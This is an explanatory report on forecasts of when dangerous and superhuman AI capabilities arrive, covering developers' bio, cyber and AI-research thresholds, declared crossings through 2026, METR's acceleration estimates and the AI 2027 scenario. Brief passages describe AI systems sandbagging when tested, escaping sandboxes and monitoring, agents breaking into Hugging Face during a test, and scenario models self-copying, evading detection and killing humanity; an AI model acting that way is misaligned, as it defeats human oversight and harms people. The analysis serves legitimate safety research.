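# Forecasts of the order in which dangerous and superhuman AI capabilities arrive

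## The capability thresholds and milestones that forecasters put in order

Some forecasts about artificial intelligence predict which abilities AI systems will gain first and how much time will pass between one and the next. Most forecasts instead predict a date, usually the year in which machines will match people at nearly all work. Four abilities recur in the forecasts of order: giving serious help to someone who wants a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, writing software better than any human engineer, and doing AI research better than any human scientist. Scenario writers, people who extrapolate measured trends, AI companies, prediction market traders and surveyed experts have all tried to put some of these in order.

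Scoring such a forecast requires a rule for what counts as arrival. For the two dangers, the rules come mainly from the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each publishes a safety policy based on capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which announced a rewrite of its policy in February 2026, calls these if-then commitments, meaning that if a model has the ability, the developer must apply the safeguards. For coding and research, many forecasters use milestones from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*.

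### Biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical model creates a kind of threat that has no ready precedent. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one, even if it plans no release. The framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

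In biology, a High model can give a "novice" (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 could. A Critical model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can use laboratory equipment to complete the whole engineering cycle of a dangerous agent with no human involved. In cybersecurity, a High model automates complete operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A Critical model can build working attacks on previously unknown flaws across many hardened, critical systems without human help, or can devise and execute new attack strategies given only a stated goal.

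Anthropic's earlier policy had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CBRN-3 covered substantial help to people with basic training, and CBRN-4 covered substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams. The 2026 rewrite has CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. Anthropic has no threshold for hacking. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's May 2025 policy described the danger but postponed setting a threshold, and that the rewrite dropped the category.

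Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels". Each is the minimal set of abilities a model must have for some foreseeable path to severe harm. The September 2025 version had one such level for weapons, at which a model gives useful help to actors with low to medium resources, and one for cyberattacks. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels in some domains, for harm that is significant but not severe.

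The categories have changed too. In April 2025 OpenAI split its old category of "model autonomy", keeping self-improvement as a category with thresholds and demoting autonomous replication and long-range autonomy to research topics. It also demoted nuclear and radiological weapons to research topics, and it removed persuasion, saying the problem needs society-wide solutions. The blogger thezvi replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI still has to do its share of that work. Google DeepMind, by contrast, announced a new critical level for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). As a result of these changes, some survey questions written around the older categories lost the standard they were measured against.

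### Coding and research

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, informally defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. Under the formal definition, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Together, the agents would do the work of 900 copies of the best engineer for every research engineer at the company. The definition covers implementing experiments but not choosing which ones to run, although Lifland and Jurkovic guess that the first such system would also have at least average "research taste".

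The AI Futures Project's later forecasts replace the superhuman coder with the automated coder, a similar milestone with a different definition. The superhuman AI researcher is a further step, a system better than the best humans at all of AI research, including choosing what to study.

OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement is below the superhuman coder, and its Critical threshold is above it. A model reaches High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. That is far less help than the 900 star engineers a superhuman coder would amount to. A model reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and can sustain that pace for several months.

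Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research from an ability to a rate of progress. In October 2024, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* set the threshold at a model that could independently do complex AI research that usually takes human expertise. By April 2026, the threshold was a doubling of the pace of AI progress, plausibly due to automation. Doubling here means two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9, a year at double the pace would bring a factor of 81.

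| Domain | Lower level | Upper level |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Help for novices or modestly resourced actors with known weapons: OpenAI's High, Anthropic's CB-1 (before 2026, CBRN-3), Google DeepMind's weapons level | Help for experts with novel weapons: OpenAI's Critical, Anthropic's CB-2 (before 2026, CBRN-4). Google DeepMind has no equivalent |
| Cybersecurity | Automation or strengthening of serious attacks: OpenAI's High, Google DeepMind's cyber level. Anthropic has none | Novel attacks on hardened systems without human help: OpenAI's Critical only |
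| AI research | An engineer's assistant for every researcher: OpenAI's High. The superhuman coder is far more demanding | Superhuman research or a sharp acceleration: OpenAI's Critical, Anthropic's doubled progress, Google DeepMind's acceleration level, the superhuman AI researcher |

A forecast that biology will come before cyber can be true at the lower level and false at the upper one, so it can't be tested unless it specifies the level. OpenAI's record gives some support for such a split. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in 2025 and in cybersecurity only in 2026, yet cybersecurity is the category in which it announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical for its then unreleased model Astra.

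### Ability, declaration and harm

A capability can "arrive" in three senses. A model may gain the capability, a developer may declare a crossing, or somebody may use the capability to do harm. Declaring a crossing means publicly treating the model as having reached a threshold, whether on proof or as a precaution. Forecasters often don't specify which of these events they mean, and the gaps between them can be long.

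In April 2026, a forecaster who counted developers' declarations that a model had crossed a capability threshold would have put the weaker of two models ahead. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and that OpenAI classed the model as High and introduced matching safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but this triggered no threshold protocol because Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

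Companies can also declare that a model has reached a threshold without proof, so forecasting a declaration partly means forecasting the company's judgment. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition, and Anthropic made a similar precautionary call for Claude Opus 4. The companies' frameworks make such decisions likely. OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and its leaders decide on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group that weighs all the evidence. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to go off before a model reaches a critical level, and may move them if it judges the model still far from danger.

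A threshold's wording can also delay a declaration that a model has crossed it. In April 2026 Anthropic conceded, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the safety report published with the model), that on a literal reading of CB-2 "many models already" gave significant help with novel weapons. It judged that this reading missed the risk it cared about and said that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold. A month later Anthropic revised the threshold. The revision may well have been right, since the old wording was loose, but it means that forecasts of "CB-2" made in March and June were about different things.

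Harm depends on a model's abilities, but also on how many people try to cause harm, who has access to the model and how good the defences are. A model that nobody outside its developer can use may have every ability in the table and cause no harm.

### How demanding the levels are

OpenAI's "High" thresholds in biology and cybersecurity are not necessarily equally hard to reach or equally dangerous once reached. The biological threshold involves a comparison with the tools of 2021, which become more outdated every year, while the cyber threshold has no baseline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies and found that all of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

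Anterola and colleagues try to put the levels on common scales. For misuse, their measure is expected harm. For each type of attack,

expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from a success. The contribution of AI is the difference between this figure with AI and without it, added up over all types of attack. They then multiply by a factor for access: 1 if anyone can use the model through a public interface, 2 if anyone can download it, and close to 0 if it stays inside the company.

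Cybersecurity has some data for estimating expected harm. Anterola and colleagues start from about $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year (90% interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion) and estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion. Limiting access to vetted customers reduces the estimate to $0.32 billion. They say that most of their other inputs are guesses. A bigger problem for comparing thresholds is that expected harm calculated this way barely reflects the step that the cyber thresholds are meant to mark. The same calculation gives $49.9 billion for a model that cannot complete the simulated attack even once, because phishing and other low-skill crime make up most of the total. The $67.9 billion and $49.9 billion estimates are both far above the paper's reference point of $1 billion, which comes from a California law that defines catastrophe at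 a much smaller scale than OpenAI does.

Perhaps for that reason, their proposed minimum threshold is a rate of complete attacks distinguishable from zero at a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and does not depend on the dollar figures. No model released before 2026 completed an attack. Fixing the budget matters because success rises with the number of tokens used and shows no plateau. The number of trials also matters, because 2 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%.

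Biology has no comparable test. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages: ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion. If all six must succeed, the overall chance of success is the product of their probabilities, which limits how much a gain at one stage can add. Raising the chance of success at ideation from 50% to 100%, for example, only doubles the product. The actual risk is somewhat higher than this product, because acquisition and delivery each have several routes and an attacker needs only one to work.

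Models have gained most at the stages where information is the obstacle. On the Virology Capabilities Test, built by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, leading models score about 52% and human experts about 22%. The evidence for the whole chain is much weaker. Anthropic ran trials of uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with other available tools. Participants' protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times with Opus 4.5, just under the preset signal level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The samples were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be noise.

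Two inputs needed to set a threshold for biology are missing. One is a test that covers the full attack chain, leaves room for higher scores and has outside validation. The other is a set of expert estimates of uplift at acquisition, formulation and delivery, where physical obstacles and the need for hands-on skill still hold attackers back. Even with both, nobody could check the threshold against events, because there have been almost no successful sophisticated biological attacks in modern times. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose no working threshold. Any claim about whether cyber or biological danger came first compares a measured completion rate for cyber with a structured guess for biology.

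For automated research, they measure speed instead of expected harm. Their threshold is AI progress at five times the earlier trend, caused by AI and lasting at least three months. This threshold reconciles OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions. Five times the normal pace for a quarter of a year adds (5 − 1) × ¼ = 1 extra year of normal progress, and Anthropic's doubled pace for a full year adds the same amount, (2 − 1) × 1 = 1. The match assumes that OpenAI's "several months" means three and that both companies use the same baseline.

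They applied the rule to Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic's best score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or about 43.6 points a year, compared with an earlier rate of 16.4. The ratio is 2.66, well short of 5. But about ten points of the gain were above trend, which is about 60% of the extra year of progress that both definitions imply. The index cannot show whether AI caused the gain. It also lags, because a model's score reflects work done before that model could help, so a superhuman coder could exist for months before a threshold based on speed detected it.

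### Why the order matters

Safeguards take time to build, and OpenAI treats the High threshold for self-improvement as an early milestone by which it should have made much of the safety and security investment that the Critical threshold will require. If a model reaches Critical in any category before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, the company's policy is to halt further development until it has done so. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to promise to develop mitigations instead of specifying them in advance.

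Some orders are also worse than others. A model with High cyber ability that can act for long stretches without direction might get past the sandboxes and monitoring that confine it, and OpenAI warns that this could compromise its ability to track every other risk. If dangerous hacking ability arrives before dangerous biological ability, it could therefore undermine the tests for the latter. Those tests already rely on human experts to judge whether a plan would work, and Anterola and colleagues note that a model may underperform when it recognises that it is being tested. If models become better than any human at research early on, the experts may no longer be able to judge whether the models' plans would work.

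Automated research would shorten some gaps between milestones more than others. Forecasters express its effect as an AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic progress is with AI help than without it. With a multiplier of 5, a year of algorithmic work at the normal pace would take about ten weeks. The same multiplier would save much less time on growing cultures or obtaining materials, so an early superhuman coder could move the arrival of Critical hacking forward by more than that of a working biological weapon.

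## The thresholds developers have declared crossed since 2025

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced five times that they were treating a new capability threshold as reached. Three announcements were precautions, one, for cybersecurity, was based on test results, and the most recent was based on what Anthropic expected of its future models. The table also includes Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, which restated the lower biological level under its new name.

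| Date | Developer and model | Threshold | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Biology, lower level (CBRN-3) | Precaution |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Biology, lower level (High) | Precaution |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity, lower level (High) | Precaution |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity, upper level (Critical) | Test results |
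| 22 September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | Biology, lower level (CB-1); CB-2 not reached | Anthropic's assessment |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic, no model named | AI research, upper level (doubled progress) | Expectations about future models |

### Biology

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which include filters that block help with weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that it could not rule out that the model needed them. It was still working out whether Opus 4 gave significant help to people with basic scientific training, and said it might return to lighter protections if the model did not.

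Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold to go without the protections, but it had improved on some tasks used as proxies for weapons work. After releasing it, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not determined that the model required them. It wanted the protections ready before they were necessary, and it expected to find faults in them through use. Anthropic noted in its announcement that its policy allowed this. The date of 22 May 2025 is therefore a poor guide to when any model gained the ability, because the model released that day was going to get the protections anyway.

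The test results were consistent with this. Opus 4 was clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic assessed at about the same time, did not come near the threshold.

Eight weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer by itself. OpenAI treated it as High in biology, again without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm, and did the same with GPT-5 the next month.

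By 2026 the lower level had become routine. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) understood Anthropic's February rewrite of the policy to mean that essentially all of its models would have ASL-3 protections from then on. In September, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, a level it had by then guarded against for 16 months.

No developer has declared that its models have reached the upper level in biology. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, it again judged that CB-2 had not been reached. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which experts used the model on one of two scenarios, about either viruses that infect bacteria or rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that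 reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days. The corresponding estimate for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days.

The quality of the work was less impressive. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of a minor variation on existing work. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not reach CB-2, but objects that Anthropic has not said what score would have counted. This is a serious gap, because without a score fixed in advance, nobody outside the company can tell how close its models are to CB-2.

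### Cybersecurity

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that the company classified as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. In August OpenAI said that its models since then, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were High but not Critical, and that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. Less than a month later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

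As evidence, it cited Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI also built a private version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. On this version, Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and needed far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate assessments led by human experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

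This is much stronger than a failure to rule something out. But one of the two routes to Critical requires working attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, and the announcement's examples concern a browser, its JavaScript component and an operating system, so OpenAI still had to judge that the results carried over to other systems. Amelia Glaese, its vice-president of research, made that claim to reporters, saying Astra could exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" without step-by-step guidance, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI initially restricted the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

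AI agents had caused cyber harm before the first declaration of Critical. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents, which did not include Astra, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cyber test. The intrusion happened because containment failed, and no attacker was trying to misuse a model.

Both cyber declarations are OpenAI's, since Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Mowshowitz wondered whether Anthropic had removed the category because its models would pass every test. Anthropic still acts as though the danger is real. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in both biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is more permissive and organisations must apply to use it. A forecaster who counts only Anthropic's declared crossings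 would therefore miss its precautions in cybersecurity, though not those in biology.

### AI research

No developer's safety policy has a threshold for the superhuman coder, so declared crossings cannot establish when it arrives. The closest evidence is the companies' own measures of how much work their models do, and these measures vary widely.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the figure at 90% for September, citing the filing for the company's stock market listing. The filing also states that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In informal polls, staff using the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, which The Indian Express'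 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes as double their estimate a few months before. Yet the best outside estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving is a factor of about 2.

The more directly these figures measure actual progress, the smaller they are. An engineer can produce 45 times as much code without having 45 times as many good ideas, and faster coding doesn't make experiments run faster. The polls are also weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't imply an equal gain for the whole company.

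Anthropic has tried to measure something broader, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. Its index rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still directing the work. A person still had to intervene in more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range. OpenAI is not known to have declared High for self-improvement as a result.

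Anthropic's threshold depends instead on the pace of progress. Outside reviewers had doubted the company's assessments for months before it declared the threshold crossed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic based that conclusion partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and METR thought the company had overlooked how much research could speed up before AI automated all of it.

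Anthropic's next risk report, in August, put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR's reviewers agreed, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the reviewers calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

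Later estimates were similar. In the Opus 5.5 card of 22 September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the estimate as at least 1.5 in that card and about 1.7 in the later card for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

METR then produced its own estimate after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. It compared how fast the company's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index grew before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate covers a much longer period than the 134 days for which Anterola and colleagues calculated a ratio of 2.66, so it is less sensitive to one unusually good model. A year at 1.9 times the earlier rate adds 0.9 years of extra progress, just short of the one extra year that the threshold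 requires. The interval runs from 0.5 to 1.8 extra years, so the true figure could be well below the threshold or well above it.

METR saw scores for three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. Including the unreleased models makes that argument much harder to defend.

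A faster pace counts towards the threshold only if AI plausibly caused a substantial part of it. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR was very uncertain about that number. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted, according to the summary in 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

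The figure of 1.9 may be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, where models may be improving faster than they are in general, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's overall range, which allows for such problems, is 1.3 to 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details would help other developers go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

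### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic changed its position on the threshold for AI research within days. On 2 November 2026, it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

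These statements are compatible because Anthropic's policy has two routes to the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to this, so the declaration does not suggest that a superhuman AI researcher exists. The other is doubled progress, which Anthropic need only "observe or expect". Zinner points out that expectations are included because benchmark scores lag, so a company that waits for proof of acceleration may act too late.

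Some observers think Anthropic had already crossed the threshold and didn't need to rely on expectations. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, four days before the declaration, based on her reading of METR's public report. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Mowshowitz likewise rejected Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered the threshold.

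The disagreement depends partly on the baseline. METR's headline figure compares the current pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress the company saw without significant help from AI. If an earlier period was faster than METR's baseline, the relevant ratio is below 1.9. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic has withheld much of the data and hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

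Anthropic's declaration is awkward to score forecasts against because it is partly a forecast itself. Someone who predicted doubled progress in late 2026 can cite the declaration, but the doubling may turn out to have happened in the summer, or may not happen until 2027. OpenAI published its own evidence of research acceleration later in November, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, called similar but less alarming.

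### The order at each level

At the lower level, developers declared the biology threshold crossed first, then cybersecurity. OpenAI is the only company to have declared both. Its cybersecurity announcement came 203 days after its biology announcement and about eight and a half months after Anthropic's announcement for Opus 4. AI research has no clear place in this order, because neither company is known to have declared a lower research threshold crossed under its current policy.

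Cybersecurity was the first domain to reach the upper level, on 1 September 2026, and AI research followed 70 days later. OpenAI went from High to Critical in cybersecurity in 208 days. Biology was the first domain to reach the lower level, but it has not reached the upper level almost 18 months after Anthropic first acted on the lower one.

The announcement dates make the order in which cybersecurity and research reached the upper level look more certain than it is. METR thought that Anthropic might have crossed its research threshold by 15 July, several weeks before OpenAI first said that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. But Astra must have had its abilities before OpenAI finished testing it. A gap of 70 days between announcements is too small to show reliably which ability came first.

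Google DeepMind's early alerts, which signal that a model is approaching a threshold, came in the opposite order to the other companies' lower-level declarations. Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the cyberattack alert in spring 2025, at about the time that Anthropic and OpenAI were declaring biology thresholds crossed. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered the weapons alert that August. Google DeepMind did not declare a threshold crossed in either case.

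### Did the biological ability really come first?

The most direct test of whether AI helps novices is a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models from mid-2025, the same period as the declarations for Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without AI. Among those with AI, 5.2% completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, or roughly four people compared with five if the groups were about equal in size.

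On individual tasks, the AI group did somewhat better. Hong and colleagues estimated that participants were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task with AI, but the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 includes a moderate reduction, no effect, and more than a doubling.

This result is evidence against a large effect on novices' ability to finish laboratory work in 2025, but it doesn't prove that the models were harmless. So few people finished that a trial of this size had only about a one in four chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate. The trial also could not test everything in the thresholds. OpenAI's High level compares a model with the tools of 2021, and an attacker might have more time or training than a volunteer. Newer models may also help more. Still, the companies declared their biology thresholds crossed before anyone had demonstrated the ability in a laboratory, and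 the first serious attempt to demonstrate it failed.

The equivalent evidence for cybersecurity is clearer. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack in the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step network simulation. The best result was 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts in April 2026 and 6 in 10 in May. With only ten attempts each time, the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck, as the 95% intervals are about 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%. The rise from zero is much more informative. Success in the simulation demonstrates a whole attack, but it doesn't establish that a model meets OpenAI's definition of High, because a simulation is easier to attack than a company whose staff are watching for intruders.

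Precaution can explain why developers still announced biology first. A cautious developer declares a threshold crossed when the chance that a model has the ability exceeds the level the developer will tolerate. It will reasonably set that level lower for biological weapons, because one mistake could kill a great many people. For example, it might act at a 5% chance in biology and a 30% chance in cybersecurity. If a model had a 10% chance of having the biological ability and a 20% chance of having the cyber ability, the developer would declare a crossing only in biology, even though the cyber ability was twice as likely. These numbers are invented, but any large difference in caution would have the same effect.

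The available tests also make developers more likely to declare a threshold crossed in biology than in cybersecurity. A developer can run a model against a simulated network many times, and repeated failure is a reason to hold off on a declaration. In biology, models were already outscoring experts on written virology tests, so those tests could not show that a model was safe. The remaining way to rule out the ability was to watch people work in a laboratory for weeks, and a company about to release a model rarely has such a trial ready. Developers may therefore become unable to rule out biological danger long before anyone is able to cause it.

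This does not establish that the cyber ability came first. OpenAI's February declaration for GPT-5.3-Codex was also a precaution, made two months before any reported success on the full network attack. Biology has no comparable test, so a model could have the ability to help with biological weapons without anyone having demonstrated it. But somebody who predicted in 2024 that serious hacking would precede serious help with biological weapons could reasonably object to being marked wrong. The prediction failed by more than eight months if judged by the dates of the announcements. However, hacking was publicly demonstrated in April 2026, while help for novices with biological weapons has not yet been demonstrated.

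## The order of capabilities in AI 2027 and rival scenarios

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, seven weeks before Anthropic declared the first biology threshold crossed. The scenario gives a dated account of OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose models speed up AI research until AI surpasses humans at everything. At the end of 2025, the models become skilled at hacking and can give useful help with biological weapons. In February 2027, they can hack nearly as well as the best humans. A superhuman coder follows in March and a superhuman AI researcher by September.

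| Date in the story | Model | Dangerous abilities | Coding and research | AI R&D progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-1 | Good hacker; substantial help with designing biological weapons | Very useful for AI research | 1.5 by early 2026 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and evade detection | Nearly matches the best research engineers | 3 |
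| February 2027 | Agent-2 | Slightly worse than the best human hackers, but runs in thousands of copies | As in January | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | None specified | Superhuman coder | 4 |
| July 2027 | Agent-3-mini | Very effective instructions for amateurs designing a biological weapon | Better than a typical OpenBrain employee | 10 since June |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Superhuman hacker | Superhuman AI researcher | 50 |

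### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

In AI 2027, OpenBrain builds Agent-1 to help with AI research, and its dangerous abilities are by-products. The training that teaches it to write code and browse the web by itself also makes it a good hacker. Because it has expert knowledge of every scientific field and can browse the web, it could substantially help terrorists design a biological weapon. OpenBrain tells the government that it has trained the model to refuse. Under the developers' policies, Agent-1 is at roughly the lower level for both hacking and biological weapons.

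In a footnote to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) forecast that in early 2026 Agent-1 would score 85% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, matching a top professional team on tasks that take the team four hours. They also forecast a score of 1.3 on RE-Bench, which would match top experts given eight hours for well-defined problems in AI research engineering. The footnote has no figure for biology.

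By January 2027, Agent-2 is almost as good as the best humans at designing and implementing experiments. Its research taste, or judgement about what to study, only matches that of a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist. When the company shows the model to the US government in February, officials are most interested in cyberwarfare. A single copy is a little worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can search for weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. Chinese spies steal the model the same month.

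Agent-3 follows in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up 30 times. Algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because experiments still need computing power and research taste is harder to train than coding. OpenBrain then uses the Agent-3 copies to build training environments for the skills they lack.

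In July, OpenBrain prepares to release a cheaper version, Agent-3-mini. An outside evaluator trains it further on publicly available data about biological weapons and finds that it gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions. The government believes that terrorists who obtained the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) might well destroy civilisation. The copy on OpenBrain's servers would be of little use to them, because its safeguards are very hard to get around. A reader can't tell when this ability first appeared, because the test took place in July and the more capable Agent-3 had existed since March.

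A single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed. The chapter about Agent-4 is set in September, while the project's table of milestones dates the superhuman AI researcher to August. The table puts a vastly superhuman researcher in November and superintelligence, which far exceeds the best human at every mental task, in December. In the darker of the two endings of *AI 2027*, an AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons in mid-2030, more than four years after Agent-1 could first have helped somebody design such weapons.

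Part of this order is true by definition. A superhuman AI researcher can do everything a superhuman coder can do, so it can't arrive first, and a forecaster can be wrong only about the gap between them, which AI 2027 puts at five or six months. The positions of hacking and biology are real predictions, but they were less central to the project's work. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) recounts a visit to the project's office, where Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, wrote four milestones on a whiteboard: superhuman coder, superhuman AI researcher, superintelligent AI researcher and superintelligence. None of them is a dangerous capability as the developers' thresholds define it. The project also published supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security, but none on biological weapons.

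### The most likely year and the median

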